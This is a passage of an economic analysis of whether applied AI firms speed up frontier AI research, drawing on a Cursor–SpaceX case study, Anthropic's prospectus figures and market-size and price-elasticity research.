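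Frontier developers become more attractive to investors only if they keep some of the profit. *Idea to reduce investment in large training runs*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests slowing AI down by reducing that profit. Its author wants to make it easy for programmers to replace one company's model with another's, so that developers have to compete purely on price, earn less and attract less investment. One way to do this would be to promote litellm, a free software library that lets programs written for OpenAI's models use other companies' models. The author admits that the plan might speed up AI adoption, but guesses that this effect would be fairly small.

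In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a supplier that sells at cost earns nothing by improving its technology. An applied firm that sends each request to the cheapest adequate model may increase the use of AI but reduce the developers' profit on each request. The theory alone does not show which effect is larger.

*AI capabilities vs AI products* mentions a related objection from March 2023, when many people expected language models to become commodities. They thought leaked or open models would be good enough that product companies would send very little money to the leading developers. Open-weight models have since become good enough for many jobs, but Anthropic's spending on computing has grown enormously, so cheap alternatives have clearly not left it short of money. That money came from investors as well as customers, and the total does not show how much of it applied firms brought in.

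The same post argues that if a founder's app enters a crowded market, its competitors will want stronger models to keep up, even if the founder pays OpenAI nothing. The post's counterargument is that a competitor left with a monopoly might invest just as much, as the American telephone monopoly did through its research arm, Bell Labs. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account of the Bell system's role in microelectronics gives this some support. But most applied firms have more than one competitor, so if one closed, the pressure on the others would hardly change.

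Some of an applied firm's sales only move money from one developer to another. If a business switches from a customer-service agent built on GPT to one built on Claude, OpenAI loses the revenue that Anthropic gains, and the pace of progress changes only if the two companies would have used the money differently. Demand for AI grows when the business would otherwise have hired more staff, bought ordinary software or left customers' questions unanswered. The first good product in a field probably adds much more new demand than the tenth.

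### Where the two views disagree

Both sides can accept that most applied firms invent nothing of general use and that frontier developers respond to money. They disagree about several matters of fact:

1. **How much of a fee pays for research.** Pass-through is the share of a dollar paid to a frontier developer that ends up as extra research spending. It is low if the dollar mostly covers the cost of answering the customer's requests, or if investors would have supplied the research money anyway.
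2. **How strongly developers respond to a larger market.** Economists have measured this response in other industries. AI developers may respond less if they cannot get more chips or good researchers.
3. **Whether the firm adds demand for better models.** It may only take customers from another AI company, or help them manage with a weaker model.
4. **Whether know-how and staff move to frontier developers.** Even if they do, the developers may already know whatever the newcomers bring.
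5. **Whether the firm's data helps to train general models.** Records of customer complaints may improve only the firm's own product, and the developer may never see them.
6. **How large the combined effect is for one firm.** The answer depends on the firm's size and on how soon a competitor would have done the same work.

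## Cursor, an applied firm that joined a frontier developer

Cursor's history bears on all six of these disagreements. Four friends from MIT founded the San Francisco company, which makes software for programmers, in 2022. They first built models to help mechanical engineers design parts, a field they knew nothing about, and then switched to a code editor, a program for writing software. The editor could complete, change and review code by sending it to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so Cursor began as the same kind of company as the calorie app's maker. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it sold access to those models long before it had one of its own.

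### What Cursor paid Anthropic

In early 2025 Cursor was Anthropic's largest customer, according to *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026), a Forbes article copied on QOSHE. Amplifying's *Cursor*, a profile on a site that tracks coding tools, repeats a claim that Cursor at one point supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. The profile gives no date, and the figure doesn't fit any period.

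The easiest check is to compare the two companies' annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Cursor's early figures come from the Forbes article and Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. Anthropic's come from Weber and Renbarger's *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (2025) and Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*. For 2026, the table uses Cursor's sales in early June, from Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk Is Unleashing SpaceX's New War Chest*. For Anthropic, it doubles the half-year revenue that Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* cites from the company's prospectus.

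| Period | Cursor's annualised revenue | Anthropic's annualised revenue | Cursor's as a share of Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About $100 million | About $1 billion | 10% |
| March to April 2025 | $200 million | $2 billion | 10% |
| First half of 2026 | $4 billion | $32.6 billion | 12% |

To supply 40% of Anthropic's revenue at any of these dates, Cursor would have had to pay Anthropic more than three times what it collected from its customers. Cursor did sell at a loss, but Sacra's estimate implies it spent only about $1.20 for every dollar of sales.

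Anthropic's own accounts also contradict the 40% claim. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that two unnamed customers each brought in 12% of revenue in 2025, and ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* adds that no customer exceeded 10% between January and September 2026. The claim is also wrong for 2024, when Anthropic's revenue was roughly $380 million. A 40% share would have been about $150 million, but Sacra puts Cursor's annualised revenue in November 2024 at only $65 million. The figure may once have been a share of something smaller, such as Anthropic's sales to makers of coding tools.

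The highest credible figure covers two customers together. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that Anthropic's top two customers accounted for about $1.2 billion, or 30%, of its roughly $4 billion in annualised revenue in mid-2025. Some investors guessed that the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* named the same companies in August 2025. Anthropic has not confirmed their identities.

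If Cursor was one of the two 12% customers, it paid Anthropic about $550 million in 2025. That would have been more than half of Cursor's sales, because its annualised revenue did not pass $1 billion until late in the year. Few applied firms have paid a frontier developer that much. But much of that money would probably have reached Anthropic anyway, because GitHub had started offering Claude in Copilot in 2024 and Anthropic began selling its own coding tool in 2025.

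### Feedback and a competing product

Besides collecting fees from Cursor, Anthropic gave it early access to new models in 2025 and used its feedback to improve them, according to the Forbes article. This is the best evidence that useful knowledge passed from Cursor to a frontier developer while Cursor was still an applied firm. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the feedback helped. Anthropic's own engineers also write code and could presumably have found many of the same faults.

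Early that year Anthropic also called Cursor to preview Claude Code, a tool that programmers run by typing commands in a text window. It did not look like a direct competitor at first, but it reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months and $2.5 billion by February 2026, more than Cursor's total of about $2 billion.

Cursor's success probably did not make Anthropic richer by prompting it to build Claude Code. When Anthropic showed Cursor the tool, Cursor had only about $100 million in annualised revenue, and most of its growth was still to come. Anthropic also sold models that were good at programming, so it hardly needed an outside company to show that programmers would pay for them.

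Competition between Cursor and Anthropic was expensive. Cursor's staff estimated in 2025 that a customer on Anthropic's $200-a-month plan could use up to $2,000 worth of computing, and a later analysis put the figure at about $5,000. Anthropic may have thought the market share was worth the expense. In the short run, though, chips used to serve subsidised subscribers aren't available for experiments, so a price war with an applied firm could slow a frontier developer's research.

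### From tuning models to building them

Cursor released Composer, its first model for coding agents, in late 2025. According to Amplifying, the Composer models are built on open-weight models from Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi. The Forbes article also mentions DeepSeek and Qwen. Cursor then trained the models further on its own data, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Intercom did something similar with Apex.

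Composer 1.5 used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning. By March 2026 it was the second most popular model among Cursor's users, and running it cost Cursor far less than renting Anthropic's large models. Like Apex, it diverted fees from frontier developers. At this stage, Cursor's own model was probably slowing the frontier slightly, on balance, unless what Cursor learned from building it mattered later.

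Cursor changed its priorities after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Its employees tried the model over the 2025 holidays and found that programmers could hand it a whole feature to build without needing to check every line. This gave Cursor reason to worry, because it sold an editor. On 5 January 2026, Cursor's leaders called a meeting titled "War Time" and made building the best coding model the company's new top priority.

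Cursor's change from an applied firm to a model developer is best dated to January 2026. Until then it had applied known methods to other developers' models. Afterwards it was trying to make better models than OpenAI and Anthropic, and by March it was publishing research towards that goal, with about 20 AI researchers working on Composer. Its techniques did not change suddenly. Composer 2, released by April, added continued pretraining, which resumes the broad training that gives a model its general knowledge, but this was also a known method. Judging by techniques alone, one could date the change later, but hardly later than Cursor's partnership with SpaceX in April.

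Only part of this case is evidence about applied firms. The fees, the feedback and most of the competition with Claude Code date from Cursor's years as an applied firm, while the joint models came after its aims had changed. Its data belongs to both periods, because the company began collecting records of how programmers work long before it decided to compete with its suppliers.

By May the gap was small on CursorBench, a coding test that Cursor designed. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, against 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. Cursor described Composer 2.5 as over 85% its own work, but it is unclear what the percentage measures.

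### The deal with SpaceX

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX had merged with his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Its AI unit had enormous data centres and few customers. That spring, Musk testified in court that the unit ranked fifth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese open-weight developers. The unit had also laid off staff, including its founding team.

Cursor, by contrast, described its training work as "bottlenecked by compute" when it announced a partnership with SpaceX on 21 April. SpaceX would let it train on Colossus, a cluster of chips in Memphis that SpaceX says is equivalent to a million Nvidia H100s. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) reports that SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year, or else pay $10 billion for the joint work. Cursor dropped a plan to raise $2 billion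 from investors.

SpaceX took up the option on 16 June, days after its shares began trading, and paid in stock. The price was more than double Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation from the previous November. The purchase closed on 14 August, when Cursor (2026) told customers that it would have access to the largest fleet of AI chips in the world.

This access may have added less to AI progress than it seems, because the chips already existed and Cursor's use of them displaced some other use. SpaceX was also renting out capacity at the time, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and to Google for $920 million a month, according to Sacra. If the chips that trained Cursor's models would otherwise have gone to Anthropic, the best AI systems might have improved faster without the partnership. If SpaceX would have used them on a weaker version of Grok, its own family of models, Cursor's team probably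 put them to better use. The public evidence doesn't show which would have happened.

### The Grok models

Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, on 8 July 2026, five weeks before the purchase closed. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that they trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training data included trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Cursor, which recorded how programmers work with their code and how AI agents use software tools. Grok 4.5 was the first model Cursor had built for more than programming. Its training data was broader than that of Composer 2.5, a coding specialist, and included science problems, research papers and other office work.

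The two companies also used AI agents to build training exercises. An engineer described a problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of agents then built and tested a realistic setting in which the model could practise. Cursor estimates that some of these exercises would have taken hundreds of engineers months to make. Cursor used its previous model for this, so its earlier work directly sped up its later work.

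Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a post in which Musk, who was selling Grok 4.5, called it an "Opus-class model", meaning about as good as Anthropic's Opus line. Cursor left its own benchmark out of the comparison with other models because an old copy of Cursor's code had accidentally got into the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage.

Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. Cognition, another AI startup, judged that Grok 4.6 had passed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but was still slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September with a larger base model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compares it with rivals on seven tests. Grok 4.7 beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on three, including legal work and electrical engineering, and lost on four, including a test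 of long programming jobs in which it scored 38.0% to Fable's 57.9%. Grok 4.7 cost $2 per million input tokens, and Fable cost $10.

So a developer that its owner had ranked fifth in the spring was close to the leaders by September. Most of this was catching up, which does not move the frontier, but Grok 4.7 moved it slightly by coming first on a few tests. A strong, cheap rival may also push Anthropic and OpenAI to move faster, or take revenue they would have spent on research.

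It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from Cursor, because Grok 4.5 had new data, new exercises and a new team all at once, and Grok 4.7 also had a bigger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning. Peers's July 2026 column, *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, gave the startup some of the credit. That seems fair, but the headline doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from Cursor's data and how much from SpaceX's chips.

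### Staff and customers' data

In March 2026, a month before the partnership, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who led product engineering at Cursor, announced that they had joined SpaceX. iDNES.cz reports that they were to work on SpaceX's Moon projects as well as on xAI. After the purchase, SpaceX combined Cursor's product and model teams with its own, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and chief executive, became a senior vice president in SpaceX's AI unit.

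Cursor's researchers were a large gain for SpaceX, which had just lost its founding researchers. The gain to the whole field was smaller. If some of the people SpaceX laid off went to other frontier developers, the industry's pool of talent changed less than SpaceX's did. Cursor's researchers had also been working on models already, though at SpaceX they had far more chips and were building general models.

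Data was more awkward, because some of what Cursor handled belonged to its customers. Cursor offers a privacy mode, on by default for enterprise teams, under which it neither stores customers' code nor trains on it. The trillions of tokens in Grok 4.5 presumably came from users without that protection. In October 2026, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor's engineers had discovered a potential problem that summer, while the purchase was still pending and they were developing Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that SpaceX introduced in August. The investigation is evidence that staff thought confidential data could have reached SpaceX, but not that any did.

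In August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It then extended the deadline and on 2 December agreed to continue, with stronger protections covering the use of its models and their outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The protections on outputs suggest that distillation was one of OpenAI's worries, since a competitor now owned Cursor.

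SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), but the product still offers models from several developers.

### Why Cursor is a poor guide to other firms

IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) calls the purchase the largest deal in the history of AI software. Cursor is the most successful of thousands of applied firms, most of them little known outside their own markets, so an estimate of applied firms' effect based on Cursor alone would probably be too high.

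Cursor's field was also unusual, because frontier developers badly want their models to be good at programming, partly to speed up their own research. Records of programmers correcting an AI agent are therefore more valuable to them than, say, photographs of meals. Cursor's buyer, SpaceX, had plenty of chips but a weak model and hardly any customers. Another applied firm would need a similar buyer to follow the same path, and there are few.

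If we generously assume that Cursor brought the whole frontier forward by a week, and that one applied firm in ten thousand does the same, the chance of becoming another Cursor adds about one minute to a new firm's expected effect. The assumed odds should be much higher for a firm building tools for AI researchers and lower for one building a calorie-counting app.

The case does show that a firm can collect what a frontier developer wants without inventing anything. Cursor gained users, usage records and experienced engineers by selling other companies' models in a good editor, and it went from the "War Time" meeting to a general model built with SpaceX in only about six months. The case also shows that a frontier developer may depend little on even its biggest customer. Cursor spent 2026 replacing Claude with its own models and then joined a rival, yet Anthropic's revenue for the first half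 of that year was nearly 14 times what it had been a year earlier.

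## Whether the firm's spending pays for frontier research

Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it could sell shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, is the best evidence so far of how a frontier developer spends its customers' money.

Only part of what customers pay an applied firm goes to the developers of the models it uses. In 2025 Cursor may have paid Anthropic more than half of its sales revenue, whereas a calorie app that uses a cheap model would pay very little for it. The money a firm pays then goes through several steps before it can fund any research.

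### Anthropic's accounts

The figures for 2025 come from The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), those for the first half of 2026 from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and those for the third quarter from Sacra's summary of the amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on 2 November.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
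|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss | Over $8 billion | $693 million | $567 million |
| Spending on compute and infrastructure | $7.3 billion | $8.95 billion | $9.9 billion |
| That spending as a share of revenue | 160% | 55% | 58% |

Many headlines reported a much larger loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money that lenders could swap for shares, and when the shares became more valuable, accounting rules treated the increase as a loss.

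More than 11,900 Anthropic customers paid at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. They supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spent about $900, after accounting for those who had left.

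Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its revenue came from applied firms. More than half of the Fortune 500 paid Anthropic at least $100,000, and most of those companies sell something other than AI.

### From a customer's dollar to research chips

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar in the first half of 2026, after spending about 15 cents on answering customers' requests and 19 cents on marketing and fees to partners. A year earlier, it kept only 2 cents after the same costs.

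The partner fees depend on how the customer buys. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Fees to partners were about $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. If all of that increase went to the cloud companies, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar they collected, though some probably went to other partners. So when an applied firm rents Claude through a cloud marketplace, Anthropic may keep only about 50 cents of each dollar after serving costs, compared with 85 cents when the firm buys directly. The cloud company's share can still pay for AI research, because Google is a frontier developer too.

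By the same estimate, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion in those six months on computing for training, research and its own staff's use of Claude, or 36 cents for every dollar of revenue. Salaries and other costs came to about another 34 cents, so in total Anthropic spent about $1.04 for every dollar it earned.

This average has fallen quickly. In the first half of 2025, spending on research computing slightly exceeded Anthropic's revenue. For all of 2025, Epoch AI estimated it at $4.1 billion, or about 90 cents per dollar of revenue. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue grew by $15.1 billion and spending on research computing grew by $4.7 billion, or 31 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

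Anthropic said its revenue per dollar of compute was rising because it had bought the capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Customers who arrived in early 2026 therefore helped to pay for that period's research chips, but Anthropic had decided how many to buy before it knew those customers were coming. Their money could only affect Anthropic's later decisions, so 31 cents is not the pass-through.

Anthropic then kept a lot of cash and signed very large contracts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion. Since its founding in 2021, it had spent only about $9.4 billion more than it had taken in from customers and others. But it will need much of that cash for its contracts. By early November, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure,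 with roughly half due before 2031 and $69.8 billion due within a year.

### Whether investors would have paid anyway

If investors would have funded the research regardless, a customer's dollar makes almost no difference to it. Anthropic's 2025 accounts fit this well. Customers covered only 36% of the $12.65 billion the company spent on its operations, and investors paid the rest because they expected much larger sales later.

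Lenders were just as willing. Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

In the largest part of the financing, a company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys TPUs (AI chips that Google designed) and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which profits when more of these systems go into service, has promised to absorb part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors supplied the remaining $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected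 portion. Not all of that difference is due to Broadcom's promise, because lenders on the protected portions are also repaid first.

These lenders committed more than five times Anthropic's yearly sales at the time. One more applied firm among its customers is unlikely to have changed their decision.

But revenue is the obvious basis for investors' expectations. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that disappointing revenue could reduce AI investment. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed some of its finances at an investor event, and within a week some current and prospective investors had cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Anthropic's quarterly growth had slowed from 144% to 47%. AI shares were falling around the world at the same time, so the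 disclosure probably doesn't explain the whole cut. Investors still bought about $81 billion of shares when Anthropic went public the following month, the Associated Press reported.

Anthropic also needs future revenue to pay for the contracts. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average, more than twice its rate of sales in the second quarter of 2026. As Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic cannot cancel most of these contracts, but many of its largest customers can leave whenever they like. Some have already moved, including Spellbook, a maker of contract-review software, which shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic started selling a competing legal product. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company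 could go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold in a year when it had planned for tenfold.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending commitments. A company in that position would surely sign fewer new spending contracts if its customers stopped buying.

The clearest sign that Anthropic also commits to buying more when its customers buy more comes from the first half of 2026. Annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May, while minimum purchase commitments, which exclude leases, also grew roughly fivefold, from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion over the half-year. One company's experience over six months can't show that revenue caused the increase in commitments, because a better Claude would have attracted customers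 and made Anthropic more confident at the same time. But the pattern is what one would expect if revenue determines how much computing a developer is willing to order.

Both accounts are partly right, but at different times. Investors' expectations of growth funded most of the research in 2025, while customers' payments in 2026 affect what Anthropic can afford in 2027 and 2028. The larger amounts raised from investors may also depend on revenue. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion, about $1.40 for each dollar of its annualised revenue. If investors had scaled that sum exactly to revenue, an applied firm paying Anthropic $1 million a year would have led them to invest $1.4 million more. That is probably an overestimate, because investors were paying for growth they expected over many years and nobody would notice a change of one part in 47,000. But they did consider total revenue, so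 each customer has a tiny effect on how much they invest.

### How invention responds to the size of a market

Economists have studied the same question in medicine, where it is easier to find changes in demand unrelated to the quality of new products. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American population. Different age groups buy different kinds of drug, so when the baby boomers reached middle age, the market for drugs that middle-aged people use grew for reasons no drug company controlled. They estimated that a 1% increase in the potential market for a category of drug led to a 4% to 6% increase in the number of new drugs in it.

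Later estimates are much smaller. In *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) found that a 1% increase in the expected market raised the number of new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) by about 0.23%. On average, one more such drug required about $2.5 billion of additional revenue. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein (2004) compared diseases for which American policy had increased expected vaccine sales with diseases the policy didn't affect. She concluded that each extra dollar of expected yearly sales led companies to spend roughly 6 cents more a year on research.

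All of these studies found that a larger market leads to more research or invention, but Acemoglu and Linn's figure is about twenty times that of Dubois and colleagues. The smaller figure seems more plausible as a guide to total effort. If a 1% larger market produced 5% more drugs, sales per drug would fall, and companies would soon have little reason to add more. Comparing drug categories can also exaggerate the total effect, because some of the scientists who develop additional heart drugs would otherwise have worked on something else.

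The accounts allow a crude comparison with AI. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, and its spending on research computing grew about fivefold, which is consistent with an elasticity of research spending with respect to revenue of about 0.6. This elasticity doesn't measure inventions, and the comparison doesn't show that the revenue caused the spending.

Two differences make it hard to apply the drug results directly. A drug company can predict an ageing population decades in advance, so it can start research early with some confidence, whereas Amodei worries about misjudging demand by a single year. A drug company can also usually buy what it needs to run another trial, while a frontier developer may have to wait for chips before running another experiment.

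### How customers respond to price

Many applied firms sell cheaper AI, so their effect on developers' income depends on how much more AI people use when the price falls. The price elasticity of demand measures this. A price cut raises total spending if the elasticity is above 1, lowers it if the elasticity is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if the elasticity is exactly 1.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated that the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above 1. Their data included purchases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many companies' models. At an elasticity of 1.1, for example, a 10% price cut would raise total spending by only about 1%. An applied firm that made AI cheaper for its customers would therefore hardly change the amount of money flowing to developers, at least in the short run.

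The result also matters for firms like AutoInference and Baseten that reduce the computing needed for each answer. Suppose such a firm halves both the computing and the price per answer. At an elasticity of 1.1, usage rises by a factor of 2.14, and the total computing used rises by 7%. The extra requests take up all the saved chips, so none are left over for research.

The long-run response could be larger, because companies need time to redesign their work around cheap AI and some uses only make sense below a certain price. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the recent pattern as a classic Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people end up spending more on it. Total spending on AI has risen while the cost of computing has fallen, but models also improved over the same period, so the rise includes spending both by customers who responded to lower prices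 and by customers who would have paid the old price for a better model.

Anthropic's own price cuts have the same problem. It estimated that they reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Some of that growth presumably came from customers who used Claude more because it was cheaper, but no published figure separates those customers from the rest.

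Estimates based on the prices of individual models also tend to count customers who switch from one developer to another, so they probably overstate how much demand across the whole market responds to price.

### When chips are short

A new customer could in principle slow research, because serving customers and running experiments use the same chips. Anthropic told investors that it treats its computing as a single resource shared by all its work, that customer demand has consistently exceeded what it could supply, and that it does not disclose how it divides the chips.

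The shortage was severe in the spring of 2026. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that renting one of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour in April, up 48% from two months earlier. OpenAI decided to close Sora, its video generator, partly to free chips for coding and business products. Its finance chief said the company was shelving projects because it lacked the computing power for them. It is unclear how many of those were research projects.

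Anthropic's customers seem to have suffered more than its researchers. Claude's API was available only 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, far below the usual standard for cloud services, and Anthropic tightened its limits on how much subscribers could use. The founder of the software company Retool preferred Claude but switched to OpenAI because of the outages. Serving customers took up no more than 27% of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026, down from as much as 44% a year before, while spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. Some of that increase was staff using Claude for ordinary work, and research might have grown faster with fewer customers. Even so, the figures don't suggest that customers were driving out experiments.

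When developers are rationing capacity, an applied firm's spending may add little to the money available for research. If Anthropic is already turning customers away, a new applied firm's requests take capacity that another customer would have used and paid for. Anthropic's income therefore barely changes, even if the new firm's bill is large and most of it is profit.

Anthropic got more chips in May by renting all of Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's large data centres in Memphis. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic wanted the site's 220,000 chips mainly to raise the limits on Claude customers. The chips were of several types, which made them a poor choice for training Grok. So extra customer demand led Anthropic to rent chips that would probably have done little for frontier training elsewhere.

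This kind of capacity is expensive. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on $5 billion of higher-priced short-term computing. Extra customers raised revenue but also the cost of serving them, leaving less of each dollar of revenue for anything else.

Customer demand can also make research more expensive for everyone else. A university group that rents chips by the hour on a fixed budget would get about a third fewer hours after a 48% price rise. Frontier developers hold long contracts, which protect most of their research from such price rises. The losses therefore fall mainly on smaller developers and academics, who matter less to the frontier in the short run but may produce some later ideas.

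Even when a developer does move chips from research to customers, it may end up with more computing for research. Each dollar that Anthropic spent on computing for customers in the first half of 2026 brought in nearly $7 of revenue, or about $5.50 after marketing and partner fees. If it could later buy chips at a similar price, it could replace the lost research computing several times over, even after paying other costs. The harm from the delay depends on how long the developer must wait for those chips.

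### As supply grows

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 15% to 20%. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems and other uses.

This leaves room for frontier developers to grow faster than the chip industry. With more revenue they can outbid other users, so customers' money can speed frontier research even if the world makes no extra chips. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of all AI computing and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's spending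 is growing threefold a year.

Once the leading developers use most of the chips, revenue can help them only by getting the industry to build more chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. To keep quadrupling the developers' computing after that point, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Factories and power supplies take years to build, so an applied firm's effect would then come from helping to convince chipmakers and their lenders that demand will last.

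The shortage may continue in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year, and demand for tokens about tenfold. Both estimates are uncertain. The demand figures mix large and small models, and efficiency improvements let a smaller model do what a larger one did the year before. If demand is outgrowing capacity, the price of using the largest models should rise. Developers would then earn more per chip, which would make it more costly to set chips aside for research.

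The effect of extra demand probably changes over time. In the first months after an applied firm appears, its requests mostly displace those of other customers or force the developer to rent expensive chips, and frontier research could even be left slightly worse off. Over the next one to three years, the revenue helps the developer take chips from other users. After that, the extra demand has a lasting effect only as far as it encourages new supply.

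### Firms that pay no frontier developer

Some applied firms run only open-weight models on rented chips. They pay a cloud company rather than a frontier developer, so their fees don't fund frontier research. If they take customers who would otherwise have bought a product built on Claude, they reduce Anthropic's income.

The size of that loss also depends on whether chips are scarce. If Anthropic has spare capacity, each dollar of lost direct sales costs it about 85 cents. If it is rationing capacity, another customer will buy what is freed up, and Anthropic loses almost nothing. A firm that moves its customers to an open-weight model during a shortage may even help frontier developers by reducing their need to rent expensive chips.

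The firm's own use of chips works against frontier research, because it bids for the same hardware. At April's price of $4.08 an hour, $1 million a year would keep only 28 Blackwell chips running around the clock, out of about 3.4 million that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Thousands of such firms together raise the price of computing, though Epoch AI attributes most of the 2026 increase to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the long run, such firms' spending also gives cloud companies a reason to order more chips.

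Cheap open-weight models also limit what frontier developers can charge. Sacra describes growing pressure on Anthropic from Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which American companies host for customers who don't want to send their data to China. Each firm that shows that an open-weight model is good enough for some job makes it easier for others to switch. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, so customers give up little by switching unless they need the newest abilities.

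An open-weight developer might attract more investment because many firms use its models. That investment would advance the frontier only if the developer, which is still behind, caught up. A firm that uses only open-weight models therefore probably slows frontier research slightly when chips are plentiful, because the leading developers don't get its money. When chips are scarce, it has almost no effect on their income.

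## Whether the firm's know-how and staff reach frontier developers

A firm that pays frontier developers nothing can still speed them up if its engineers know something that would improve frontier models, the developers don't already know it, and it reaches them. Researchers know a fair amount about which kinds of know-how improve frontier models, but much less about which know-how leaves applied firms.

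### What an optimisation improves

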